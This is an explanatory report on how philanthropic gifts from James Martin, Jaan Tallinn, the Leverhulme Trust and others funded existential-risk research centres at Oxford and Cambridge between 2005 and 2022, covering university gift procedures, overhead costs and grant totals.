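# Philanthropic money behind Oxford and Cambridge existential-risk research, 2005 to 2022

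## The research centres and how a university spends a gift

Existential-risk research is the study of events that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy most of humanity's future potential, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence. Between 2005 and 2022, three centres at Oxford and Cambridge did much of this work. Five donors paid for most of it: James Martin, a writer and consultant on computing; Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped found Skype; the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit that Tallinn co-founded; the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research; and Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker whose money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

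The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy in 2005, initially for three years. It had around 40 staff at its peak, in the years just before the pandemic, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of its longest-serving researchers. The institute closed in April 2024.

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. According to CSER's *About us*, the first postdoctoral researchers started only in September 2015, and the full-time team then grew to fourteen. Since 2023 the centre has belonged to the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity.

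CSER's staff launched the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) in 2016 with a ten-year grant from the Leverhulme Trust. CFI works on artificial intelligence in general. Cambridge leads it, and Oxford's FHI took part. CFI and CSER are now both part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity.

Private money mattered so much because the usual research funders had little reason to pay. Sandberg observes that academic funders prefer work with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and a clear disciplinary home, and in 2005 FHI had none of these. Price made a related point when the University of Cambridge announced the plan for CSER, saying that the risks sounded like science fiction and that leaving them outside "serious" investigation for that reason was an added danger. Public funders would pay for neighbouring subjects. The European Union funded FHI's first major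 project, which ran from 2006 to 2008 and concerned the ethics of human enhancement. FHI's staff wrote the papers they owed and tried to protect some time for the questions they had come to work on.

### From offer to post

The form in which a donor offers a gift determines much of what follows. An endowment is a sum that the university invests so that the returns pay for work indefinitely. This is an expensive way to fund research. If a university could safely spend 4% a year (an assumed rate, for illustration), £1 million would yield £40,000, less than the annual cost of one junior researcher. A seed gift is a small early donation that pays for setting up an organisation and seeking larger grants. CSER had its first postdocs three years after it was founded, and a centre needs money during such a period.

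Donors also choose how much to restrict a gift. The recipient may spend unrestricted funding on any of its work, while restricted funding is tied to a named project or post. Early on, FHI was short of unrestricted money, so its staff pursued academic grants that drew them into less relevant research. Sandberg quotes a worry from the time that private donors would then hold that research against the institute.

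Under the University of Cambridge's *Procedures for Handling Donations* (2025), a head of department may accept gifts of up to £100,000 on the university's behalf. Larger gifts go to the Vice-Chancellor, the head of the university. Gifts from the same donor to the same department are added together, so a second gift of £60,000 also goes to the Vice-Chancellor. A committee of the university's Council advises on gifts of £4 million or more and any likely to attract public interest. These thresholds are recent, but the ethical guidelines behind them date from 2001 and so covered the whole period. The guidelines originally set the threshold for committee advice at £1 million. Their criteria include whether a gift would limit freedom of inquiry, create conflicts of interest or impose extra costs on the university.

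Oxford also has a committee that reviews donations, and it applies similar tests. The *Ethical Gift Giving Policy* of Christ Church, an Oxford college, reproduces the university's guidelines, which add a presumption that once the university has approved a gift from a donor, it will approve the next one unless circumstances have changed. The same few donors gave repeatedly in this field, so the first approval of a donor's gift mattered most.

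Even after the university accepts the money, a host department has to want the post before it can be created. At Cambridge the faculty board or head of department considers it first, then the School, the group of faculties above. Some posts also go to central committees or to the Regent House, the body of academics and officers that governs the university. The head of department must also check that the gift fits the department's plans and that the department's budget can cover any costs the gift does not.

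The gift then has to be placed in an account. Cambridge's fundraising office, Development and Alumni Relations, releases donations only to an account code ringfenced for the gift's purpose. The finance manager of the department or School supplies the code, and the department commits to spending the money on the donor's terms. Oxford places gifts in whichever of its trust funds has the closest purpose. This can take a long time. Sandberg reports that it took 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account within the Faculty of Philosophy, after both the funder and the university had approved it. One of the institute's administrators jokingly turned that number into a unit of work called "the Oxford".

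The department can now recruit, and the length of the contract it offers depends on how the donor pays. If a donor pays for three years in one lump sum, the researcher can have a three-year contract. If the donor pays by instalments, the University of Cambridge lets departments wait until all the instalments have arrived, offer one-year contracts and renew them as the money comes in, or carry the risk of non-payment themselves. FHI's contracts usually ran for two or three years, partly because dismissing anyone at Oxford was nearly impossible, so a short contract was the only practical way to take a chance on an unusual candidate. By Sandberg's rough estimate, the institute offered an extension to about 30% of the people it hired.

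When the contract ends, the post ends too unless new money extends it. A centre can hold back unspent money as reserves to cover costs when a grant ends or is late. Restricted gifts are poorly suited to this because the department has promised to spend them on something in particular, so a centre can have a large income but almost no reserves. Cambridge also normally requires a formal contract or trust deed for money that will sit unspent for more than about five years.

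The university is the employer, and the donor has no vote on who gets the job. Cambridge does not count money as a donation if the giver keeps control over appointments. In its *Donor Charter* (2024), the University of Oxford promises to keep donors informed about recruitment to the academic posts they support, but reserves the right to nominate candidates and run the selection. A donor can still choose the subject of a post before giving, and can decline to fund it again.

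The centre's director may not have the final say either. FHI's appointment panels included outside members of the faculty, and candidates had to look respectable to them. Sandberg writes that senior hires from disciplines other than philosophy were nearly impossible, and that the preference for conventional academic careers in practice blocked some candidates from under-represented groups. Sandberg was involved in this dispute and admits that the history is not unbiased; the faculty might well describe the same decisions as ordinary quality control. But the faculty clearly had the power to block appointments, since from 2020 it froze all hiring at the institute, which then could not fill a post even with a willing donor and a good candidate.

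### What £1 million buys

A researcher costs a university much more than their salary. Overhead is the share of a grant that pays for buildings, administration and services, and British universities calculate it per researcher. The University of Cambridge's *Briefing note* of 2019 divides overhead into estates costs, such as premises, cleaning, utilities and security, and indirect costs, such as libraries, computing, and the personnel and finance departments. A project's full economic cost is its direct costs plus its overhead.

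Charities seldom pay all of that. Cambridge expects a charity to meet the whole direct cost of a project and as much overhead as the charity's rules allow, which is often not much. The Office for Students, which regulates English universities, reports in *Annual TRAC 2024-25* (2026) that institutions in England and Northern Ireland recovered 55.8% of the full cost of research sponsored by UK charities in 2024–25, with income of £1,175 million against costs of £2,107 million. The proportion was much the same towards the end of the period this report covers. The *Research Financial Sustainability Data Pack* (2023) from UKRI, the government's main research funding agency, gives 57% for each year from 2019–20 to 2021–22.

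Those percentages exclude American foundations, because the statistics count overseas charities as "industry", along with commercial sponsors. Recovery in that category was 76.5% in 2024–25, which is little guide to any particular foundation.

Public money covers part of the costs that UK charities leave uncovered. UKRI's *2026 to 2027 grant data tables* show £26.1 million for Cambridge from a fund that supports charity-sponsored research. If a philanthropic gift is for a specific project, Cambridge can register it in its research grants system, and some charities' gifts then count towards that fund.

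Suppose a donor gives Oxford £1 million to spend only on postdoctoral researchers. The University of Oxford (2026) lists the cost of a Grade 7 researcher, the usual grade for someone with a doctorate, at between £50,501 and £61,363 a year, including the employer's tax and pension contributions. A point in the middle of that range is £56,430. UKRI's *Funding assurance programme* gives sector-wide quartiles for overhead in 2025–26. The indirect and office-space rates together come to £64,831 per researcher at the lower quartile and £80,546 at the upper, so overhead is more than the cost of employing the researcher. Alternatively, a donor could cap overhead at 15% of the gift, the percentage in FLI's 2015 grant competition.

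| Terms of the gift | Salary cost per year | Overhead the gift pays per year | Researcher-years from £1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full overhead, lower-quartile rates | £56,430 | £64,831 | 8.2 |
| Full overhead, upper-quartile rates | £56,430 | £80,546 | 7.3 |
| Overhead capped at 15% of the gift | £56,430 | £9,958 | 15.1 |

Capping overhead at 15% roughly doubles the research that a £1 million gift pays for. It leaves £850,000 for salaries, compared with between £410,000 and £465,000 at full overhead. If the donor means 15% of salaries rather than 15% of the whole gift, the gift pays for slightly more research, 15.4 researcher-years.

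However, the buildings and services still cost the same. At these rates, fifteen researcher-years generate between £0.98 million and £1.21 million of overhead, of which the donor has paid £150,000. The university has to find the other £830,000 to £1.06 million, which is about as much as the donor gave. That probably overstates the real burden, because the rates are averages and an extra philosopher needs a desk and some of the finance office's time but not a new library. The host department may receive little of the overhead the donor pays. Under the split in Cambridge's 2019 note, the central university keeps 80% of overhead from charities, which would leave the department £30,000 of the £150,000. A department in that position has a fairly good financial reason to be lukewarm about a centre that donors think they are paying for in full.

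Prices from within the period give similar results. Cambridge's 2019 note lists an overhead of £65,746 for each full-time office-based researcher, and the researcher in its sample project costs £45,000 a year. At those rates, £1 million bought 9.0 researcher-years at full cost and 18.9 under a 15% cap. Cambridge's overhead was slightly above the sector's upper quartile for 2020–21, as given in UKRI's *TRAC Quartile Rates* (2021). If Oxford resembles Cambridge, 7.3 is therefore a better guess than 8.2 for the full-cost case above.

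Real projects also have costs other than salaries. In the same Cambridge sample, the researcher costs £135,000, and travel and other costs add £60,000. With that mix, the capped gift would fund about ten researcher-years, nearly a third fewer than if it all went on salaries.

### Who gave to whom, and when

Among the gifts and grants that reached the three centres, with the Oxford dates mostly from Sandberg, were these:

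| Date | Donor | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | James Martin | Oxford Martin School, then called the James Martin 21st Century School |
| 2006–2012 | James Martin, through the school | FHI |
| 2012–2014 | Oxford Martin School, through its Future of Technology programme | FHI |
| From 2012 | Jaan Tallinn | CSER |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | FHI |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | FHI researchers |
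| December 2015 | Leverhulme Trust | CFI |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | FHI |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | FHI |

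## James Martin's endowment and the Future of Humanity Institute's first decade

James Martin made his fortune teaching business executives about computers. He studied physics at Keble College, Oxford, in the 1950s and later worked for IBM. During a sabbatical in 1977, he travelled the world lecturing executives on the coming computer revolution, which earned him his first million dollars, according to the Los Angeles Times (2013). He turned the lectures into a business and wrote more than 100 textbooks. His best-known book, *The Wired Society*, described a world of networked personal computers when most people could not imagine owning one.

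According to the Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin*, one of Martin's major concerns was that people with deep but narrow skills were losing the ability to tackle big questions. He thought universities were partly to blame. Guinnessy (2005), in *Oxford tackles the future*, reported that Martin wanted a leading university to make multidisciplinary work on humanity's biggest problems one of its most important activities. He chose Oxford over an American university because he expected Americans to look for technological solutions, and he wanted researchers to consider the human side as well. He told Garner (2005), in *Technology guru sets up 21st Century School*, that the idea came from a meeting in Bermuda about three years earlier with John Hood, who later became Oxford's vice-chancellor.

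James Martin had already given to Oxford before he endowed the new School. Times Higher Education had reported his promise of £670,000 a year for an Institute for Science and Civilisation, which the School then absorbed.

Bostrom was then a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford. According to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), he learned of Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, and made his case to the university's development office. Former staff also say that Bostrom won Martin over at a dinner by talking about existential risk. Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner happened when and says there was no single turning point, so the story is best treated as folklore. He had to persuade a fundraising office and one enthusiastic donor rather than a panel of academic reviewers.

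FHI was one of the School's first institutes. The School planned to begin its research programmes in October 2006, but FHI counted its publications from November 2005. Sandberg writes that FHI's job within the School was to look for long-term, overarching issues while the other institutes took narrower subjects. Martin spoke up for FHI on his visits to Oxford and took a special interest in its research. The School's director, Ian Goldin, wanted every institute to be able to explain how its research could change the world.

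### The endowment and the matching pledge

Martin's 2005 gift was an endowment of $100 million. The Independent's *Computer pioneer gives Oxford £60m to solve the world's biggest problems* valued it at £60 million and reported that Oxford had invested it to give the School about £3 million a year in perpetuity. This 5% return is slightly higher than the 4% assumed in the earlier illustration.

Other accounts give different figures for the same gift, up to £100 million. Most of the variation comes from the exchange rate. The pound fell sharply in the financial crisis, so a dollar sum converted in 2009 is larger in sterling than the same sum converted in 2005. In March 2009 journalists converted $50 million to £36 million, which would make $100 million worth £72 million. That is probably where Ough's figure of "more than £70 million" comes from. A year later the pound had recovered a little,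 and Philanthropy Impact's *Oxford University matched funding appeal raises $100m in a year* gives the 2005 gift as £66 million. The highest figure, £100 million, appears in Garner's *Tycoon gives Oxford £36m to tackle threat of climate change* (2009) and looks like a dollar amount with the wrong currency sign.

The best of these figures is £60 million because it dates from the year of the gift, though it is still a round number. The pound was worth about $1.80 in the summer of 2005, so exactly $100 million would have been nearer £55 million.

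In March 2009 Martin offered the School another $50 million on condition that other donors matched it. An outside donor would offer money for a research project at Oxford, and if the School decided that the project met its criteria, Martin would contribute the same amount. The first donor offered £800,000 for research into inner-city life, which gave the researchers £1.6 million. Goldin, who had been afraid that the crisis would discourage donors, advertised that Martin would double their gifts.

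By April 2010, thirty donors had given at least $1 million each, according to *Future-proofing costs, but Oxford can cover it* (Newman, 2010). They included the financiers George Soros and Adrian Beecroft, along with charities and companies. The Oxford Martin School announced a total of $100 million, half of it from Martin. The other half averaged about $1.7 million per outside donor, and the total averaged about $5.3 million for each of the 19 projects funded.

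FHI does not seem to have received any of the 19 awards. The James Martin 21st Century School's *Special edition summer newsletter 2010* (2010) lists 29 institutes and programmes after the challenge and marks 15 of them as new. Four of the older institutes, which worked on emerging infections, stem cells, migration and ageing, have a newly funded project beside their names. The 15 new entries and these four projects account for all 19 awards, and FHI's entry is not marked as new or as having a newly funded project. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* says the pledge strengthened institutes like FHI, but any benefit must have been indirect.

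The $1 million minimum gift may explain this. It was worth about £650,000 to £720,000 at 2009 and 2010 exchange rates, and FHI's individual supporters gave only about £760,000 in total in the decade before 2016. Matching works well for subjects that rich people already want to fund, such as vaccines and solar energy, but it raises much less for a subject with a few small donors, however much the person offering the match likes it.

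### What reached the institute

FHI received fixed-term grants from the School but never owned any of the endowment. The School could extend the grants or let them lapse. The first was enough for a few people for three years, and with its extensions it came to £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. In 2011 FHI won a second round of funding through the School's Future of Technology programme, worth £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014, and a private donor added £225,000.

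The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* gives 2012 as the end of the School's direct funding, which seems to contradict this. The discrepancy arises because the second round paid for a separately named body, the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology. Bostrom directed both from the same offices, and people at the time treated them as one organisation.

| Source | Years | Amount | Share of total |
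|---|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1,300,000 | 30% |
| Martin School, Future of Technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1,200,000 | 27% |
| Private donor, supplementing that programme | 2012–2014 | £225,000 | 5% |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £900,000 | 21% |
| Other private individuals | Before 2016 | £760,000 | 17% |
| Total | | £4,385,000 | 100% |

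Martin's two commitments to the School totaled $150 million, or between £90 million and £110 million depending on the exchange rates used. The £2.5 million FHI received from the School was therefore between 2% and 3% of Martin's giving.

That comparison is a little unfair to the School, because an endowment's capital is not meant to be spent. A better comparison is with the £3 million a year that Oxford expected the endowment to produce. FHI's first grant averaged £186,000 a year over seven years, about 6% of that income. Fourteen of the institutes on the 2010 list predate the matching challenge, and £3 million split equally among them would have given each £214,000. So the School was treating FHI roughly as it would treat any other institute. Martin is supposed to have been captivated by existential risk, but the school he endowed worked mostly on other things.

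Even so, Martin's money was probably decisive. *James Martin's death*, a 2013 post on the LessWrong forum, claims that FHI would not have existed without him. The post is a tribute and may exaggerate, but it is hard to name another funder who would have paid for an institute with this brief in 2005.

The total in the table averages about £440,000 a year from 2006 to 2015. Income was much lower at the start and much higher by the end. The fullest account of the later position is *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014). Nick Beckstead, a research fellow at FHI, spoke to Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed it, to find out how much more money FHI and its Cambridge counterpart could use. By then FHI's annual budget was about £700,000, which paid for nine researchers, two project managers and an administrator.

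Philanthropic money paid for more researchers at FHI because the university usually waived full economic costing for posts funded by philanthropists, which it did not do for posts funded by the research councils. A researcher cost FHI about £55,000 a year in salary, national insurance, pension, office rent and an £8,000 charge for university infrastructure. Travel, workshops and a share of administrative support brought that to £77,000. At the lower figure, £1 million paid for 18 researcher-years, and the School's first grant would have paid for between three and four people, about the institute's size at the time.

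Sandberg summarises FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016 as 60% from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. The figures in the table roughly agree. If the £225,000 counts as a private gift, the shares are 57%, 21% and 22%; if it is excluded, they are 60%, 22% and 18%.

However, the 60/20/20 split compares only what FHI's main private backers contributed up to 2015, so quoting it as a breakdown of the institute's whole income overstates its dependence on Martin. It omits European Union funding for research on human enhancement, for which Sandberg gives no figure. It also omits the $1.8 million (about £1.2 million) that FHI researchers won from the Future of Life Institute in 2015. Including that money would reduce the Martin School's share to about 45%, though there is a case for leaving it out, since it arrived at the very end of the period and paid for little of the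 earlier work.

The label "academic" also understated FHI's reliance on philanthropy, because much of the money it covered was almost certainly Martin's, passed on by the Oxford Martin School. Ó hÉigeartaigh said in 2014 that more than 80% of the budget came from "industry and academic funders" through two large projects. One ran until April 2016 and must be Amlin's. The other ended in August 2015 and was almost certainly the Future of Technology programme. If that programme's £1.2 million lasted four years, it provided £300,000 a year, the same as Amlin's £900,000 over three years. Together they come to £600,000 a year, or 86% of the budget.

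### Working with little money

In its early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. The institute needed other income, and the first large source was the EU's human enhancement project, ENHANCE, which covered technologies that might make people think better, feel happier or live longer. FHI and its neighbour, the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, took the part on cognitive enhancement. Anders Sandberg built the project's website and helped organise its workshops in 2006 and 2007.

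FHI wanted to do much of the ENHANCE work regardless of the EU's money. Its first web page announced four research programmes, on global catastrophic risks, the long-term effects of future technologies, maximising human potential, and the ethics and public perception of enhancement. Bostrom and Sandberg had both belonged to online communities of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to radically improve human biology, well before the EU paid either of them to study enhancement. Their 2009 paper on methods of cognitive enhancement was FHI's most cited article by 2011, according to Timelines Wiki.

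The EU grant probably had more effect on how long FHI worked on enhancement, and in what form, than on whether it did so. By about 2010 the staff had concluded that enhancement was likely to matter less in the coming years than catastrophic risk and artificial intelligence, and most of them stopped working on it.

The insurance project is a much clearer case of funding shaping the research. Amlin was a reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers against very large losses. Reinsurers use computer models of hurricanes, earthquakes and other catastrophes to decide what to charge and how much to hold in reserve. If they all use the same model and it underestimates hurricane losses, they will all hold too little in reserve and may fail together. Amlin wanted to know whether shared models were creating this risk, as shared assumptions had among banks before 2008.

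The Oxford Martin School's *FHI & Amlin join forces to understand systemic risk* (2013) announced a three-year project under Bostrom's direction, with a project leader and three full-time researchers. The academics who worked on the question included Sandberg, a neuroscientist by training who had known nothing about insurance a couple of years earlier, according to MS Amlin's *Computer models*. In November 2015 the collaborators published a white paper with contributions from 30 academics and people in the industry. The paper introduced a scorecard for firms and regulators to measure how much systemic risk their use of models was creating, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models* (2015).

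This was respectable work on a real problem. Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking later took over the research. Its *Preventing insurance industry bankruptcy cascade requires more diverse risk models* describes a study that found the industry would be much stronger if it widely used four models instead of one. Still, the failure of several reinsurers would be a far smaller disaster than human extinction, and Sandberg concedes that the project "was not a natural fit".

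Amlin's money also left little for other research. It paid for four people for three years at £75,000 per person per year, almost exactly what FHI calculated a researcher cost with proper support. The industry money did help FHI hire an administrator and a general project manager, both badly needed.

FHI's staff had complained early on that chasing academic grants distracted them from their main questions, and a bigger budget only partly solved the problem. By 2014 only two researchers, Bostrom and Daniel Dewey, could spend nearly all their time on what they considered most important. Dewey, an AI safety researcher, held a fellowship funded by a large gift from Alexander Tamas, a private donor. The other researchers could largely do the same, but under fairly substantial constraints from institutional funders.

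Tamas's gift was solely for Dewey's fellowship, which is about as restricted as a gift can be, but it left Dewey free to choose his questions. This complicates the usual preference for unrestricted funding, because a grant that pays for a researcher may be less confining than one that pays for a result.

FHI's high output in these years is hard to explain if scarcity did so much harm. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute reported 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and 5 books, with another 32 papers in preparation. For a director and three researchers, that is about one paper or chapter per person per month. In 2014 Ó hÉigeartaigh said a typical FHI researcher produced four papers a year.

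The early publication count probably makes the institute's start look better than it was. The count begins just as the institute opened, so it must include work begun elsewhere, such as a paper by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark on the probability of a doomsday catastrophe, published in *Nature* in December 2005. Sandberg also thinks that a fair amount of the early work may have been done to satisfy grants. The staff felt strong pressure to produce papers that other academics would recognise, which would tend to lengthen the list of publications. The high output was therefore partly a result of the shortage of money.

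In 2008 Bostrom and Milan Ćirković published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that helped to establish the subject, and FHI held a conference on it in Oxford. The same year Bostrom and Sandberg published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, the copying of a human mind onto a computer. All of this was central to what FHI had set out to do. The stronger argument that more money would have helped is that it would have made the institute bigger, since it is hard to argue that a richer institute of the same size would have done much more on its main questions during this period.

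Some evidence for that comes from people FHI could not hire. In about late 2012 it advertised one position and found four highly qualified applicants it would have liked to hire, but it had money for only one. FHI hired another a year later, and a different organisation hired a third a couple of months after that. Ó hÉigeartaigh estimated that more funding would have given FHI a few more years of valuable research. More recently, FHI had found two very good candidates for project manager and could afford only one. Both men in the conversation worked for FHI and had reason to make its need look pressing, as Beckstead acknowledged, but their examples are specific and not especially self-serving.

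The shortage also took up senior staff's time. FHI had two project managers, half an administrator and half a personal assistant to support 16 researchers and associates. One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's main tasks was to spare Bostrom meetings with funders and routine management. Some useful projects were too small or too unusual for academic funders, such as prizes of a few thousand pounds for students who wrote dissertation abstracts on FHI's subjects. Ó hÉigeartaigh considered these a cheap way to get to know promising young researchers.

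Private gifts could pay for such things, but FHI received few of them, reporting about ten between 2008 and 2010. Individuals gave £760,000 before 2016, an average of about £76,000 a year, which was enough for one researcher with support.

In April 2014, FHI had about £100,000 in reserves, including its general-purpose funds, which was enough for seven weeks of spending. It had recently spent some of its reserves to keep two researchers whose grants had ended before the next ones began. Such gaps were common, and FHI wanted about £50,000 more to cover them. It had no guaranteed grant income after April 2016. The project that paid for its conferences, its visitors and Bostrom's salary would end in August 2015, and nobody had yet agreed to fund a replacement.

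## Jaan Tallinn's gifts to Cambridge and Oxford

In the summer of 2011, Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, who had spent his career with computers and thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving artificial intelligence as from heart disease or cancer. Price tells the story on CSER's website. He later took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity College, Cambridge, where colleagues queued to thank him for Skype. In 2012 the two of them and Martin Rees founded CSER.

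According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, Tallinn came across an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, in 2007. He spent most of a year reading Yudkowsky's other writings and then gave $5,000 to the institute where Yudkowsky worked. By 2018 he was supporting 11 organisations with different approaches to AI safety, hoping that one would succeed. CSER also studied climate change, nuclear war and biological weapons. Tallinn told the magazine that these subjects were "gateway drugs" that might lead people to worry about AI.

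### The seed gift

The University of Cambridge announced CSER in November 2012, before the centre had premises or any long-term funding. The university's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* credits a "generous donation" from Tallinn but gives no sum. The best available figure is from Popular Science, which puts his initial outlay at close to $200,000, or about £125,000 at the exchange rate then. The magazine published this six years later and does not give its source, but its reporter interviewed Tallinn at length, so the figure probably came from him.

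FHI later calculated that a researcher with proper support cost £77,000 a year. At that rate, £125,000 would have paid for one researcher for about twenty months.

Part of the gift paid FHI for some of the time of its manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also became CSER's acting manager, initially for six to twelve months. FHI used the money to hire part-time staff to take over some of his work. The rest of the gift paid for lectures, workshops, publicity and staff time on grant applications. CRASSH, a Cambridge humanities research centre, hosted CSER and provided logistical support, so CSER did not have to pay for its own administration.

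FHI was short of managers, so lending one to a new centre that might compete for the same donors was generous. But setting up CSER was one of FHI's highest priorities, and Price had already proposed that the two centres apply for academic grants together.

### The European bid and the bridging gifts

The first joint application, "A New Science of Existential Risk", went to the European Research Council, the European Union's main funder of academic research, in January 2013. The application was for enough money to run CSER's first research programme for five years. Price, Rees and Bostrom led the bid with Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist known for work on sustainability and on what one generation owes the next.

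The bid passed the first two rounds of assessment, but the council rejected it in the final round. CSER had expected to hire a full research team in spring 2014 if the bid succeeded, but the first postdocs started about eighteen months later than planned.

CSER said afterwards that the council had ranked the bid highly. This is the applicant's own account, but it is believable because the bid had survived two rounds. It also complicates Sandberg's explanation of why the field depended on private donors. A public funder was willing to take existential risk seriously in 2013, at least when the applicants included an eminent astronomer and an eminent economist, and CSER may have come fairly close to starting with public money.

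Two new donors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz, then helped CSER pay for another year of fundraising. Wage worked in finance and belonged to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Elenowitz was managing director of Golden Seeds, a New York fund that invests in young companies, and had worked with Cambridge's fundraising office before. CSER did not announce how much either gave. Their money covered much the same things as Tallinn's: workshops, lectures, grant applications, building a network of researchers, and publicity.

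These gifts paid for almost no research directly, so their value depends on the grants that followed. The most striking is the Leverhulme Trust's £10 million for CFI, about eighty times Tallinn's initial outlay. Cambridge won it with a proposal developed with CSER's executive director, according to the Future of Life Institute. The ratio overstates the seed gift's effect, because other donors had contributed by then and the founders' reputations must have helped a great deal. But CSER probably could not have kept applying for grants without someone paying a manager to do it.

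### FHI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

Tallinn also gave to Oxford, where FHI had received more than $310,000 from him by 2018. Open Philanthropy once estimated FHI's budget at about $1.1 million a year, so his gifts would have covered a little over three months of its budget. He told Popular Science that FHI was "the most interesting place in the universe". Tallinn (2025), in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, recalled that when he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it was in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a few more at FHI.

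In 2017 Tallinn began to give on a larger scale through an intermediary, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). Andrew Critch, a mathematician who worked on AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley, founded it that year to help university research groups. In December Tallinn gave about $5 million to its grants programme, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. The timeline lists no grants to Oxford or Cambridge up to April 2018, and the recipients it names for that period were American organisations, including FLI and Yudkowsky's institute.

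BERI was more useful to the two universities as a provider of services. It is a US charity that gives research groups free support, so a donor who wants to help FHI can pay BERI to buy or do something for the institute. This is a considerable advantage because putting money through Oxford's accounts could be slow. *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, puts Tallinn's total giving to BERI at more than $7 million by July 2022.

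### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's awards

In 2019 BERI passed about $2 million of Tallinn's money to a new body, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Critch set up with Tallinn's support. The fund collects applications, has a changing group of assessors evaluate them, and recommends which applicants donors should fund. At first the grants it recommended came from its own account. From 2020 Tallinn and Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, also gave directly on its recommendations.

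| Round | Recipient | Paid to | From the fund's account | From Tallinn | From McCaleb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, third quarter | CSER | University of Cambridge | $40,000 | | |
| 2019, fourth quarter | CSER | Cambridge in America | $50,000 | | |
| 2020, first half | CSER | BERI | | $20,000 | |
| 2021, first half | CSER | Cambridge in America | | $145,000 | |
| 2021, first half | CSER | BERI | | $37,000 | |
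| | CSER total | | $90,000 | $202,000 | $0 |
| 2020, second half | FHI, Research Scholars Programme | University of Oxford | $218,000 | $30,000 | |
| 2021, first half | FHI | BERI | | $478,000 | $17,000 |
| 2021, first half | FHI, Centre for the Governance of AI | BERI | | $253,000 | $17,000 |
| | FHI total | | $218,000 | $761,000 | $34,000 |

Cambridge in America is a US charity that passes donations to the university. The fund's records list the source of the $218,000 as "SAF", which is almost certainly a misprint for the fund's own account. The table leaves out $10,000 that McCaleb gave to the Future of Humanity Foundation, a separate body.

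These totals are higher than the ones people usually quote. The EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* gives over $200,000 for CSER, and the same site's *Future of Humanity Institute* gives nearly $250,000 for FHI. Both figures match the awards paid directly to the universities, $235,000 for CSER and $248,000 for FHI. They leave out the money that went through BERI, which raises CSER's total to $292,000 and FHI's to $1,013,000, about four times the figure usually quoted for FHI.

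The records list the grants the fund recommended, some of which may never have been made, but US tax filings suggest that these were paid. According to Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a charity called Founders Pledge gave BERI $20,000 in 2020 for its work with CSER, the amount the fund had recommended. In 2021 it gave BERI $1,596,000 for several projects, including CSER and FHI. Tallinn's awards to the two centres through BERI that year totalled $768,000, which fits within that sum.

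All of FHI's 2021 money went through BERI, whereas the 2020 awards had gone to Oxford. The fund does not explain the change, but the reason may be FHI's 2020 hiring freeze, which made outside help more useful than money in a university account.

McCaleb's $34,000 was under 3% of the $1.3 million in the table. Tallinn gave the rest, either directly or through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's own account, which he had funded through BERI. On paper, FHI received money in these years from Tallinn, McCaleb and the fund, and some of it arrived from BERI. Counting these as four independent sources would understate how much FHI depended on Tallinn.

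Tallinn's known gifts by 2022 total about $1.3 million to FHI and about $490,000 to CSER, including the seed gift. So he seems to have given much more to the Oxford institute than to the Cambridge centre he co-founded. The CSER figure could be too low, since Popular Science reported only his initial contribution and he may have given more before 2019. In 2021 he also gave $1 million to the Cambridge research group of David Krueger, who works on AI safety. That was more than three times what the fund recommended for CSER in all its rounds.

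These were small sums for Tallinn by then. Kahn (2020) reported in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* that Tallinn kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020), Tallinn committed to giving, each year from 2020 to 2024, at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. The minimum for 2021 came to $14.4 million, and he reported $22 million of grants in *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (2022). His awards to CSER and FHI that year were about 4% of the $22 million.

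Neither centre received an award in the second half of 2021 or in 2022. The Centre for the Governance of AI received $591,000 in late 2021, but the fund's records no longer list it as part of FHI. The records include only successful applicants, so they do not show whether CSER or FHI applied.

### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses grants by a method it calls the S-process, short for "simulation process". Several recommenders judge the applications separately, and a calculation combines their judgements without requiring them to agree. According to the fund's *SFF-2021-H1-process recommendations announcement* (2021), the round that produced most of FHI's money had six recommenders and two donors, Tallinn and McCaleb.

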